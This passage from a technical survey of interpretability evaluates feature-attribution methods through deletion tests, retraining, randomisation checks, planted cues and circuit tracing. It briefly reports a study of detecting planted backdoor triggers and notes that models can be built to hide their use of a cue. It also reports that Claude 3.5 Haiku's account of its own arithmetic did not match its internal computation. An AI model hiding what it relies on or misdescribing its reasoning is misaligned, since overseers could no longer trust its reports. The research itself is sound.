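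Chrysostomou and Aletras normalised comprehensiveness by dividing the drop in probability by the drop for a blank input. In the worked case above, if a blank input gives 0.20, the score is 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86. For a network trained on Yelp reviews, the comprehensiveness of DeepLift's explanations was 0.16 on other Yelp reviews, 0.21 on short film reviews and 0.23 on long ones. Random scores got 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLift's lead was 0.04 each time. The network was more sensitive to any deletion in the film reviews, and the explanations were no better. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an attribution method on new kinds of text only if it beats random scores there.

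Subtracting the random score doesn't remove the problem entirely. Deleting one long passage may produce a stranger text than deleting the same number of scattered words, and an explanation method may favor one of these patterns.

### Retraining after each deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed to make the damaged inputs familiar by retraining. Their procedure, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

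1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with the method under evaluation.
2. Replace the top-scoring pixels, from 10% to 90% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A better method should produce a lower accuracy.

They repeated the training five times for each setting. With 18 sets of scores and three collections of photographs, this required 540 altered datasets.

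With retraining, gradients and integrated gradients did worse than random scores at every level of deletion on all three datasets, although they had seemed to work without retraining because accuracy fell quickly. Ordinary SmoothGrad also failed to beat random scores with retraining, but two variants did far better. One squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

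The basic methods failed partly because of how ROAR ranks pixels. The scores had signs, so a pixel with a large negative score ranked last even if it strongly affected the output. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores to rank pixels by magnitude, the basic methods outperformed random scores, but only slightly.

A more basic limitation of ROAR is that it evaluates new networks instead of the one that produced the explanation. Suppose a table has two identical columns and the original network uses only the first. A correct explanation marks the first column. After that column is removed, a new network learns to use the second, accuracy stays the same, and the explanation looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone. They measure accuracy at several levels of deletion, hoping to see a sudden drop at that point.

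Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to show that deletion tests with and without retraining can give very different results. Each example had 16 features, four of which contained a signal about the label. All 16 also contained the same random disturbance, at different strengths. Hooker and colleagues deleted the twelve features without a signal first, as the worst possible ranking would. The accuracy of the original linear model fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until all twelve were gone. They concluded that testing without retraining had wrongly rewarded a bad ranking.

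But a least-squares model fitted to such data gives weight to the twelve features, because subtracting them cancels the disturbance in the other four. The original model used them, which is why its accuracy fell. The retrained models could cancel the disturbance by comparing the four remaining features with one another. ROAR correctly showed that the data allow the label to be predicted without the twelve features, but this does not show whether the original model used them.

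### Blurred maps score better

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that blurring heatmaps improved their ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the model that produced it. It also improved 78 of 81 scores on ROAD, a variant designed to stop the shape of the deleted region from revealing the label.

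The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If scattered pixels are missing, a new network can infer much of what they showed from the pixels around them, but it cannot do this for a solid block. On photographs of birds, Song and colleagues deleted half of each image at random, independently of the network. Retrained networks were right 71% of the time when the missing half was scattered pixels and 28% when it was a single rectangle. With 90% missing, the figures were 62% and 5%.

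Before any blurring, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82–95% of the variation in accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the amount deleted. An early sign of this came in 2021, when *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reported that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR score level with those of two methods whose maps were already smooth.

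This casts doubt on the success of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad in Hooker and colleagues' comparison. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the image. The two may have won because they found what the network used, or only because they deleted solid blocks.

Song and colleagues also construct a case in which a completely uninformative explanation gets the better ROAR score. Two features are independent coin flips, and the label equals the first. One explanation method marks whichever feature a given model relies on. If the model relies on the second feature, deleting it leaves the first, and a retrained model predicts perfectly. Another method always marks the first feature, whatever the model does. Deleting that feature always reduces retrained models to guessing, so this method gets the better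 score.

These results do not prove that blurring makes a map worse. A network may use neighbouring pixels together, and a blurred map could then pick out the right region better. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps along with their ROAR scores, and do not argue for abandoning the test. They warn that their results may not carry over to text, where neighbouring words are less alike than neighbouring pixels.

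### Teaching the network to accept gaps

Retraining would be unnecessary if the original network could already handle missing words. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) start with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT trained to fill in masked words. That training masks only about 15% of the words, whereas a deletion test masks up to 100%, and fine-tuning for a new task can make the network lose its ability to handle masks.

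They therefore change the fine-tuning by masking words in half of the examples in each training batch. For each of these examples, they pick a masking rate between 0% and 100% at random and mask that share of the words. Across 16 datasets, this did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text. When every word was masked, normally fine-tuned networks did worse than always guessing the most common class. The new networks matched that guess, which is about the best possible without words.

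Madsen and colleagues also tested statistically whether the networks' activations looked normal on masked text. They repeated the test for each explanation method, since the words an explanation selects are not a random sample. Only the networks with the new training passed consistently. They point out that such a test can detect strange inputs but cannot prove there are none.

In their deletion test, they mask the top-scoring 10% of the words, compute new scores for the altered text, mask the next 10%, and so on. Computing new scores helps with redundancy. In the example with "awful" and "dreadful", the second word can rise to the top after the first has gone. The result is the area between the accuracy curve for random masking and the curve for the method, so higher is better. These are the results for single sentences from film reviews:

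| Method | Scores with signs | Sizes only |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | – | 12.2 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | – |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods based on masking are the most faithful, but the table suggests that keeping the signs of the scores matters more than the choice of method. With signs, the test can mask the words that support the right label and leave those that oppose it, so the network switches to the wrong label and accuracy falls below chance. Without signs, leave-one-out is only a few points ahead of the gradient methods. On a dataset of artificial reasoning questions, integrated gradients, leave-one-out and beam search all scored between 40 and 41 with signs.

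This approach evaluates the network that people will use, and needs no retraining for each explanation method. But it cannot help someone who wants to explain an ordinary network they already have. The new training also teaches the network to predict the label from whatever words remain, much as in conditional removal. If the other words make a deleted word easy to infer, the prediction may hardly change, even if the network relies on that word when it is present.

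### Steerling-8B

Masking can also be part of a language model's training from the start. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model from Guide Labs, learns by reconstructing texts in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, has been replaced with a mask token. By the end of training, the model has learned that the mask means there is no information at that position. Models trained only to predict the next token have no equivalent token.

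Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first, agreement, is that when someone changes the input, the output changes by the amount the scores predict, within a chosen tolerance. The second, validity, is that training has prepared the model for the changed input. For example, if a score predicts that masking a word will lower the output by 5 and the output falls by 4.8, the score meets the agreement condition for a tolerance of 0.2. It meets the validity condition only if the model has learned to process masks.

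These conditions distinguish a wrong explanation from an unfair test, either of which can produce a poor deletion score. They also require the explanation's scores to have the right size, whereas comprehensiveness depends only on which words rank highest.

Steerling-8B was trained on inputs with whole tokens replaced by masks, which is a good argument for the validity of tests that mask whole tokens. However, the model's input scores come from integrated gradients, which follow a path from a mask baseline to the actual word. Only the two ends of this path are states the model was trained on, although Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe the whole path that way. The points between are blends of a mask and a word, which never occur in training.

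Agreement also depends on whether the other words stay in place along the path. In the toy model, "good" scores −2 if "not" stays in place, which is exactly the effect of adding "good", but 0 if both words move together. The published formula describes the path of a single token and doesn't specify what happens to the others. If the other tokens stay in place, the score approximates the effect of masking that token, which one extra run of the model would measure exactly.

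The four interpretability metrics that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues define for Steerling-8B concern its built-in concepts, such as whether it detects the right ones in a text, and do not measure agreement for the input scores. The computation needed for training seems manageable, since Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much.

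### Grading a method on what it optimises

The test scores an order of masking words by how fast the network's performance falls, and the beam search in the table above looks for the order with the best score. Beam search wins for that reason, and leave-one-out sometimes beats it only because the search cannot try every order.

LIME has a milder form of the same problem. It also learns from deletions, so it does well on ERASER partly because it was built for that kind of task.

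Whether this matters depends on the claim. If someone wants to know which words to mask to change a prediction, an explanation optimised for that purpose is the right one, and the test directly measures how well it works. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar regard this optimisation as an advantage of their approach, because a valid measure of faithfulness that takes little computation can guide the search for better explanations. But the test result does not show that masking methods reflect how the network reaches its output more closely than gradient methods do.

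A good deletion score is more informative for a method that never deletes anything. AttnLRP, for example, did well when tokens were replaced, but it could easily have done badly. A removal method could also plausibly fail if the test changes the input in a different way from the explanation, for example if the method masks words to score them and the test replaces them with other words.

### Too many measures

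Deletion tests are harder to compare when explanations have different forms. Removing the top-scoring pair of words deletes twice as many words as removing the top-scoring word, and a pair of phrases may cover most of a sentence, so a fair test has to hold the number of deleted words constant. In 2025 Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein published a framework for comparing scores for single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases on several properties, not only faithfulness. The wider conclusion of Sun's thesis is that no single form of explanation or measure of quality is enough for every task.

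*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) collects 362 publications on the automatic evaluation of explanations and sorts their metrics into 41 groups, classified by seven desirable properties such as fidelity, plausibility and consistency. It reports that the field still has no agreed metrics or standard procedure. Two papers can therefore name different methods as the most faithful without contradicting each other, if one deletes words from the input to an ordinary network and the other retrains the network.

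## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows the right explanation of an ordinary network's prediction, so deletion tests cannot check an explanation against it. Researchers can make this check possible by altering the network or its training data so that they know at least part of the right answer in advance.

### Randomising the network

If someone destroys what a network has learned, explanations of its predictions should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and making new heatmaps after each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs. They also randomised single layers while leaving the trained weights in the others. Separately, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had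 memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The similarity of heatmaps was measured in several ways. Rank correlation compares the order of the pixels' scores, with or without their signs. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of two maps by their average, spread and pattern.

The gradient method and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially when the weights were randomized. Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values when passing gradients back through each ReLU unit, failed because it gave almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed. The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using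 a trained network.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. The shape of a bird was still visible in their maps after many layers had been randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute scores stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply slopes by pixel values, so a black pixel scores zero and a bright one usually doesn't, whether its slope is −1 or +3. The image therefore stays visible in the map, and someone who looked only at absolute scores could mistake a map of an untrained network for a real explanation.

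### When maps should stay similar

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects that the result of comparing maps for trained and untrained networks depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map highlights the digit for a trained network and may do the same for an untrained one. The two maps can therefore be similar even if the method has no fault.

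Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the correct maps should differ between a trained network and a random one. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for the random one, so it passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld report example maps but no similarity scores. Still, a few clear examples are enough to show that Guided Backprop does not ignore the network completely.

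Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the similarity measure and the order of randomisation. (Five of the six had helped to introduce LRP, which also does poorly on the test.) One factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. For two maps of unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero. A method that produced pure noise would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do well.

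Starting the randomisation at the top also leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a plain stretch of lake, the output can't depend on it, so a faithful map should still give the lake no importance. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential when the weights above them are randomised. Suppose one group of units has activations at least five times as large as those of another group of the same size. If the stronger group's total contribution through random weights is positive, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the weaker group at most a 6% chance of exceeding it. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising that layer may hardly affect the output, in which case the explanation shouldn't change much either.

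Binder and colleagues ran a deletion test that blurred the top-scoring patches of photographs, and found that Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did better than gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This is nearly the reverse of the ranking from randomisation tests. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should respond to the network's weights, but recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether they do, not to rank the methods that pass.

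The test result can depend more on the network than on the method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the test on three networks that locate objects in photographs. Guided Backprop's output changed strongly under randomisation in EfficientDet-D0 and much less in another network. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so Guided Backprop works there like the plain gradient. They used only 15 images, but the reason for this difference does not depend on the sample.

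If a method fails the test, its maps for that kind of input would look much the same without any training, so they are poor evidence of what the network learned. Failing is a fault in the method only if the correct explanation should have changed. Passing shows only that the method's scores depend on the weights in some way, and even random noise would pass if the software used the weights to generate it.

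### Planting words in text

To find out whether an explanation points to the right place, researchers can plant a cue in the training data that the network has to use. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with invented words, written here as #0 and #1. They inserted the words at random positions in copies of real texts and labelled the copies by one of three rules:

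- **Single word:** #0 means one label and #1 means the other.
- **Word in context:** the same rule applies, but only if a third invented word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both words are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The copies made each dataset 20% larger. On new texts that contained the cue, networks trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, while networks trained on the altered data were right at least 99.7% of the time and so had learned to use the cue. This check is less conclusive for the second rule, because a network that ignored the third word would also classify all of these texts correctly. Bastings and colleagues discouraged networks from ignoring it by adding some of the invented words to other training texts without changing the labels.

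They then measured how many of the top-ranked words belonged to the cue, counting the top word for the first rule and the top two for the others. These are the results for single sentences from film reviews, using BERT and an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network:

| Method | BERT: single | In context | Ordered | LSTM: single | In context | Ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 99% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 50% | 51% |
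| Gradient times input | 29% | 58% | 31% | 100% | 76% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 58% | 71% | 100% | 87% | 71% |
| LIME | 98% | 88% | 77% | 100% | 84% | 85% |

The simplest method worked best for BERT, but it found only about half the cue words for the LSTM when the rule involved more than one word. Precision also depended on small choices in how a method was applied. Averaging a word's slopes, which lets positive and negative ones cancel, reduced the gradient's precision for BERT to 41–44%. For integrated gradients, changing the baseline from mask tokens to padding reduced precision for ordered pairs from 71% to 14%.

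The size of the gradient did much worse in the masking test by Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, which favours signed scores, than in the test by Bastings and colleagues, which only checked whether the cue words received the highest scores and so did not put unsigned methods at a disadvantage. Bastings and colleagues trained only one network per setting, and real cues are rarely as distinctive as a new word that always determines the label.

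Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, planted ordinary words instead. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in reviews labelled negative. Networks with attention learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy, which they could do only by using the articles. For one such network, the articles made up 7.9% of the words in the reviews and received 8.6% of the attention.

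Models that select a rationale and predict from it did much better, finding the articles nearly perfectly in almost every setting. Zhou and colleagues then made the task harder by letting the articles in only one half of each review depend on the label. The articles in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. The rationales still consisted almost entirely of articles, but some included uninformative ones and left out informative ones, especially with Lei and colleagues' method. A reader would wrongly conclude that the uninformative articles had influenced the prediction.

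### Planting marks in images

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) describes an early test with objects pasted onto scenes. An object should matter more to a network trained to name objects than to one trained to name scenes. Zhou and colleagues criticize designs in which several cues match the label, because the network can be accurate while ignoring the cue the researchers expect it to use.

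In one experiment, researchers gave each bird photograph one of two labels chosen at random, so that the species no longer helped to predict the label. They then altered part of each photograph in one class by adding a watermark or noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or colour. Of 100 networks, 70 reached over 95% accuracy, which they could do only by using the alteration.

For these networks, nearly all of the attribution should fall in the altered region. If the region covers 40% of the photograph, a random map puts about 40% of its attribution there. The altered regions averaged that size, and SHAP, the best of five methods, put an average of 69% of its attribution in them. Its result depended strongly on the kind of alteration and was best for watermarks.

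The unaltered photographs were often harder to explain. A network can recognise them by the absence of a watermark, so the place where the watermark would have been is relevant. LIME can test a watermark's effect by covering it up, but it cannot add one to a photograph that lacks it.

### Cues that nobody is looking for

A developer who suspects that a network relies on a hospital's tag can check whether the heatmap highlights it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also help a developer who has no such suspicion. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and linked one class to a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They classed a network as reliant on the cue if adding the cue switched more than 85% of predictions to that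 class, and as normal if this rate was below 10% for every class and cue.

When the researchers knew the cue and had images that contained it, heatmaps could reveal that a network relied on a tag or stripes, but they were less effective for blur. Heatmaps could also wrongly suggest that a normal network relied on a cue. On images without the cue, heatmaps for normal networks and for networks that relied on the cue were too similar to tell apart reliably. This is a serious problem for a developer whose test images lack the cue.

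They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, and warned only some of them about possible cues. Without a warning, neither heatmaps nor two other kinds of explanation helped people notice that a classifier relied on a cue. With a warning, only one kind of explanation helped, and only when the cue was visible. It measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the prediction.

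Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, questioned the similarity measure behind part of this result. They made ideal heatmaps, which marked the planted stripe whenever a network relied on it, and heatmaps of pure noise. The measure gave a similarity between reliant and normal networks of 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise. Maps can therefore score a high similarity even when they contain information about the cue.

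They instead trained a classifier to tell from a heatmap whether the network behind it relied on a planted cue. On pictures of simple shapes, it was right 72–83% of the time for networks it had not been trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. For pictures without the cue, it was right 84–90% of the time on those from the class linked to the cue and 59–69% on the others. Heatmaps can thus contain information that people miss. But the classifier had learned from the maps of 140 networks, half of which relied on the same cue, and a developer checking a single suspect network has no such collection.

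### Triggers and a blank map

In 2023 Casper and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods on image classifiers with planted triggers. A trigger is a pattern that makes a network give a particular answer whenever the pattern appears in an image. They scored each heatmap by its average difference per pixel from a map that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but all except occlusion, one of the oldest methods, almost always did worse than a blank map.

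The measure can score a useful map worse than a blank one. Suppose a trigger covers 400 of an image's 10,000 pixels. A blank map is wrong by 1 on each of those 400 pixels, so its average error is 0.04. Another map gives 1 to half of the trigger, 0 to the other half and 0.1 to the rest of the image. Its average error is (200 + 960) / 10,000 = 0.116, nearly three times as high, although a person could easily use it to find the trigger. Casper also notes that a map need not cover the whole trigger to be informative. He adds that a blank map is still easy to beat, because a map that marked a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else would have a lower error.

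None of the networks in these experiments was trained to hide its use of the cue, but a model can be built so that its explanations look harmless.

### Features that cancel noise

Planted-cue experiments usually count any attribution outside the cue as a mistake, which can be unfair. In Zhou and colleagues' photographs with altered brightness, for example, a bright patch may have been altered or may just be part of a bright scene. Comparing the patch with its surroundings would help a network tell which, and the surroundings would then affect the output even though they are unrelated to the label.

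A feature that helps in this way is called a suppressor variable. Let the label s be +1 or −1, equally often, and let d be a random disturbance that has nothing to do with s. A model receives two features:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

The function f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the label exactly, because x₂ is the disturbance d contained in x₁. If d is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the sign of x₁ alone gives the right label 69% of the time, and x₂ alone does no better than chance.

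For s = 1 and d = 3, the input is x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. The methods give these scores, with a baseline of zero for integrated gradients:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | +4 | −3 |
| Shapley value, marginal removal | +4 | −3 |
| Shapley value, conditional removal | +0.88 | +0.12 |

Every method gives x₂ a non-zero score. Haufe and colleagues described this problem in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings. In 2023 Wilming and colleagues, including Haufe, derived the scores that popular explanation methods give in a similar two-feature problem, and found that most gave importance to the suppressor.

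They regard this as a failure, and for some purposes it is. A neuroscientist who takes a large weight to mean that a brain region is involved in a disease could end up studying a region that only helps to cancel noise. To fix this in linear models, Haufe and colleagues replace the weights with a measure of how each feature varies with the model's output. In the example, this measure is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

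The non-zero scores are also defensible as explanations of the model. Changing x₂ from 3 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 4, so a sensor fault in x₂ would spoil the prediction, and a score of zero would not show this. The mistake is to conclude from the scores that x₂ is related to the label. The negative sign can be misread in a similar way, because a high x₂ is evidence against the positive label only for a given value of x₁.

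### Which passage did a language model use?

Language models often answer questions using a document, but they may also rely on facts learned in training. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues tested whether highlights show which source a model used (*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, 2025; accepted by *Computational Linguistics* in 2026).

They gave models passages that contradict what the models had learned. For example, a model that would otherwise place the football club Newport County's headquarters in Newport receives a passage that places them in Ankara. If it answers "Ankara", the answer must have come from the passage. The answer "Newport" counts as coming from memory, but this is less certain because the passage in this example also mentions Newport. Other tests used an irrelevant passage, two passages with different false answers,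 or one irrelevant and one contradictory passage.

They compared four methods on five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Three of the methods were leave-one-out, integrated gradients and the weights of one attention head in the last layer. The fourth, MechLight, searches all layers for the attention head that most directly favours the model's answer over the alternative and uses that head's attention weights as the highlights.

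One measure was how much the five highest scores reduced uncertainty about the source of the answer, where 100% would mean that they always revealed it. With a single contradictory passage, the reduction was about 20% for leave-one-out, 17% for MechLight and 9% for the other two. With two passages to choose between, it was about 25% for MechLight and 18% for leave-one-out.

Sun and colleagues were surprised by the weak results for integrated gradients and attention, because both had done well in deletion tests on the same task. The weak result for integrated gradients may be partly due to the settings, which were only 10 points on the path and a baseline of padding tokens. That baseline also did badly in most of Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT.

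Integrated gradients gave little indication of whether the model had used the passage, but when the model had used it, the method located the copied word fairly well. Methods were scored on the average of 1 divided by the answer's rank, so first place counts as 1 and fourth place as 0.25. With two passages, MechLight scored 0.53, integrated gradients 0.44 and the last-layer attention head 0.16.

All four methods did worse on long passages. When there were two passages, leave-one-out and integrated gradients tended to favour the second even when the answer came from the first, while the two attention-based methods favoured the first. Swapping the passages did not remove these biases. They could come from the methods, from the models' own sensitivity to position, or from both.

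MechLight is also given the two competing answers, which it needs to choose an attention head. It would often lack this advantage in practice. When Sun and colleagues examined cases in which the top five highlights missed a copied answer, the highlights often fell on words such as "The" and "What", or on names next to the answer.

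## What attributions show about internal computation

A planted cue lets researchers check whether an explanation identifies the part of the input that a network relied on, but it doesn't show what the network did with that part. A claim that the network internally represents and uses something in a certain way needs further evidence, because very different computations can produce the same outputs.

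### Two networks, one function

The function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, needs only one ReLU unit, and there are two ways to build it:

x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The first network starts from x₁ and subtracts the amount by which it exceeds x₂, if any. The second starts from x₂ and subtracts its excess over x₁. The two agree on every pair of numbers. For the input (2, 1) and a baseline of zeros, x₂ is the smaller number all along the integrated gradients path, so the slope is always 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂:

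| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Hidden unit | 1 (on) | 0 (off) |
| Output if someone holds the hidden unit at 0 | 2 | 1 |

Any method that uses only the outputs, or their slopes with respect to the input, must give these networks the same scores. This includes gradients, leave-one-out, LIME, Shapley values and every interaction score. Explaining more inputs or trying more baselines would not distinguish the networks, because their outputs are the same for every input. The last two rows of the table differ between the networks, but computing them requires access to the hidden unit.

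Sundararajan and colleagues wanted networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions. A network often has more parameters than it needs, so training can produce different parameter settings that compute the same function, and they consider it undesirable for the scores to differ between those settings. Their stated aim was to understand input-output behaviour, and they acknowledge that they did not address "the logic employed by the network".

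Barez and colleagues write that of two models with identical behaviour, one may rely on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. This can be true of networks that agree on every input someone has tested, which is the usual situation, but not of networks that agree on all possible inputs, since a shortcut that fails on some input produces a different output there. When the networks have only been shown to agree on tested inputs, input attributions may be useful because computing them involves running the networks on altered inputs, where their outputs might differ.

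### Scores that depend on the wiring

DeepLIFT and some versions of LRP can give different scores to networks with identical outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with the pair

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

Both networks output 1 at (3, 1). With a reference input of zeros, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in the first network, and 2 and −1 in the second. The attributions differ because the first network subtracts 1 after x₁ passes through its own ReLU, and the second subtracts it before.

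Nobody could infer this from the scores, because the weighted sum ⅔x₁ − x₂, which has no threshold, also gets 2 and −1 at this input. A method's scores can therefore depend on a network's internals without describing them. For the same reason, passing a randomisation test is weak evidence about mechanism.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Input scores can show that the two numbers matter, and an interaction score can show that they matter jointly. Both would be true of almost any procedure for adding, including the one taught in schools, so these scores reveal little about which procedure the model uses.

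Lindsey and colleagues instead traced the model's internal features and found two main parallel paths for adding 36 and 59. One path estimates the answer. Internal features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate another for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. An internal feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 activates another for sums ending in 5. The model then combines a sum near 92 with a last digit of 5 to get 95.

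The "6 plus 9" step works like an entry in a memorised addition table. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), the companion paper on methods, explains why the model needs a step like this. A unit adds up its inputs before applying its nonlinear function, so each number contributes separately to the total. Suppose a unit should switch on only when two numbers sum to 5. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same four contributions. If the first two totals are positive, at least one of the others must be too, and the unit switches on for a wrong sum. Recognising a sum therefore takes more than one step.

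Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by reversing the activation of groups of internal features. When they did this to the group for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The answer stayed roughly the same size, but its last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. The same change to the group for 9 produced 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so they warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

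The same "6 plus 9" internal feature was active when the model processed a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, and predicted the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the internal feature with one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998. The number 59 does not appear in the citation, so no input score could have identified it.

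When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This description does not match the paths that Lindsey and colleagues found.

### Reading attention weights as importance

The network computes an attention weight for each position in the text, so these weights look like a ready-made explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the 2019 dispute about them mostly concerned recurrent text classifiers with a single attention step. In these classifiers, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a list of numbers for each word. The classifier then predicts from the attention-weighted average of these lists.

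Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explained a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They found only weak agreement. On long film reviews, the rank correlation of attention weights averaged 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On a task of sorting hockey messages from baseball messages, both averages were below 0.15.

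Jain and Wallace found that changing a classifier's attention weights often left its prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the classifier put most of its attention on "waste". They constructed another set of weights that favoured "was", and the output was still 0.01, which is strongly negative. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched for new weights separately for each text, so no trained network had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. A two-class classifier turns a text, 179 words long on average, into a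 single number, and many different weightings can give the same number.

"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. The first was to fix all the attention weights to be equal and retrain the classifier. On two news datasets, the F1 score hardly fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so attention contributed almost nothing there and there was little for the weights to explain. On hospital records, where the task was to detect diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The second test was to train the same classifier from eight random starting points and measure how much the attention weights varied by chance. For diabetes, they already varied a lot on texts without the diagnosis, which made the alternative weights constructed in "Attention is not Explanation" less impressive.

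The third test used a network trained to give nearly the same predictions as the original while making its attention as different as possible. On film reviews, the two networks' predicted probabilities differed by 0.022 on average, while their attention differed by an average of 0.62 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. Alternative attention weights can therefore come from a real trained network.

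The last test was whether the weights would help a simpler classifier that processes each word without its neighbours. These are its F1 scores with different weights:

| Weights | Film reviews | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| From the original network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.700 | 0.503 |

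Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights learned in ordinary training contain some information about which words matter for the task. This seems right, but that information is about how the words relate to the labels. It does not show that the original network relied on each word in proportion to its weight.

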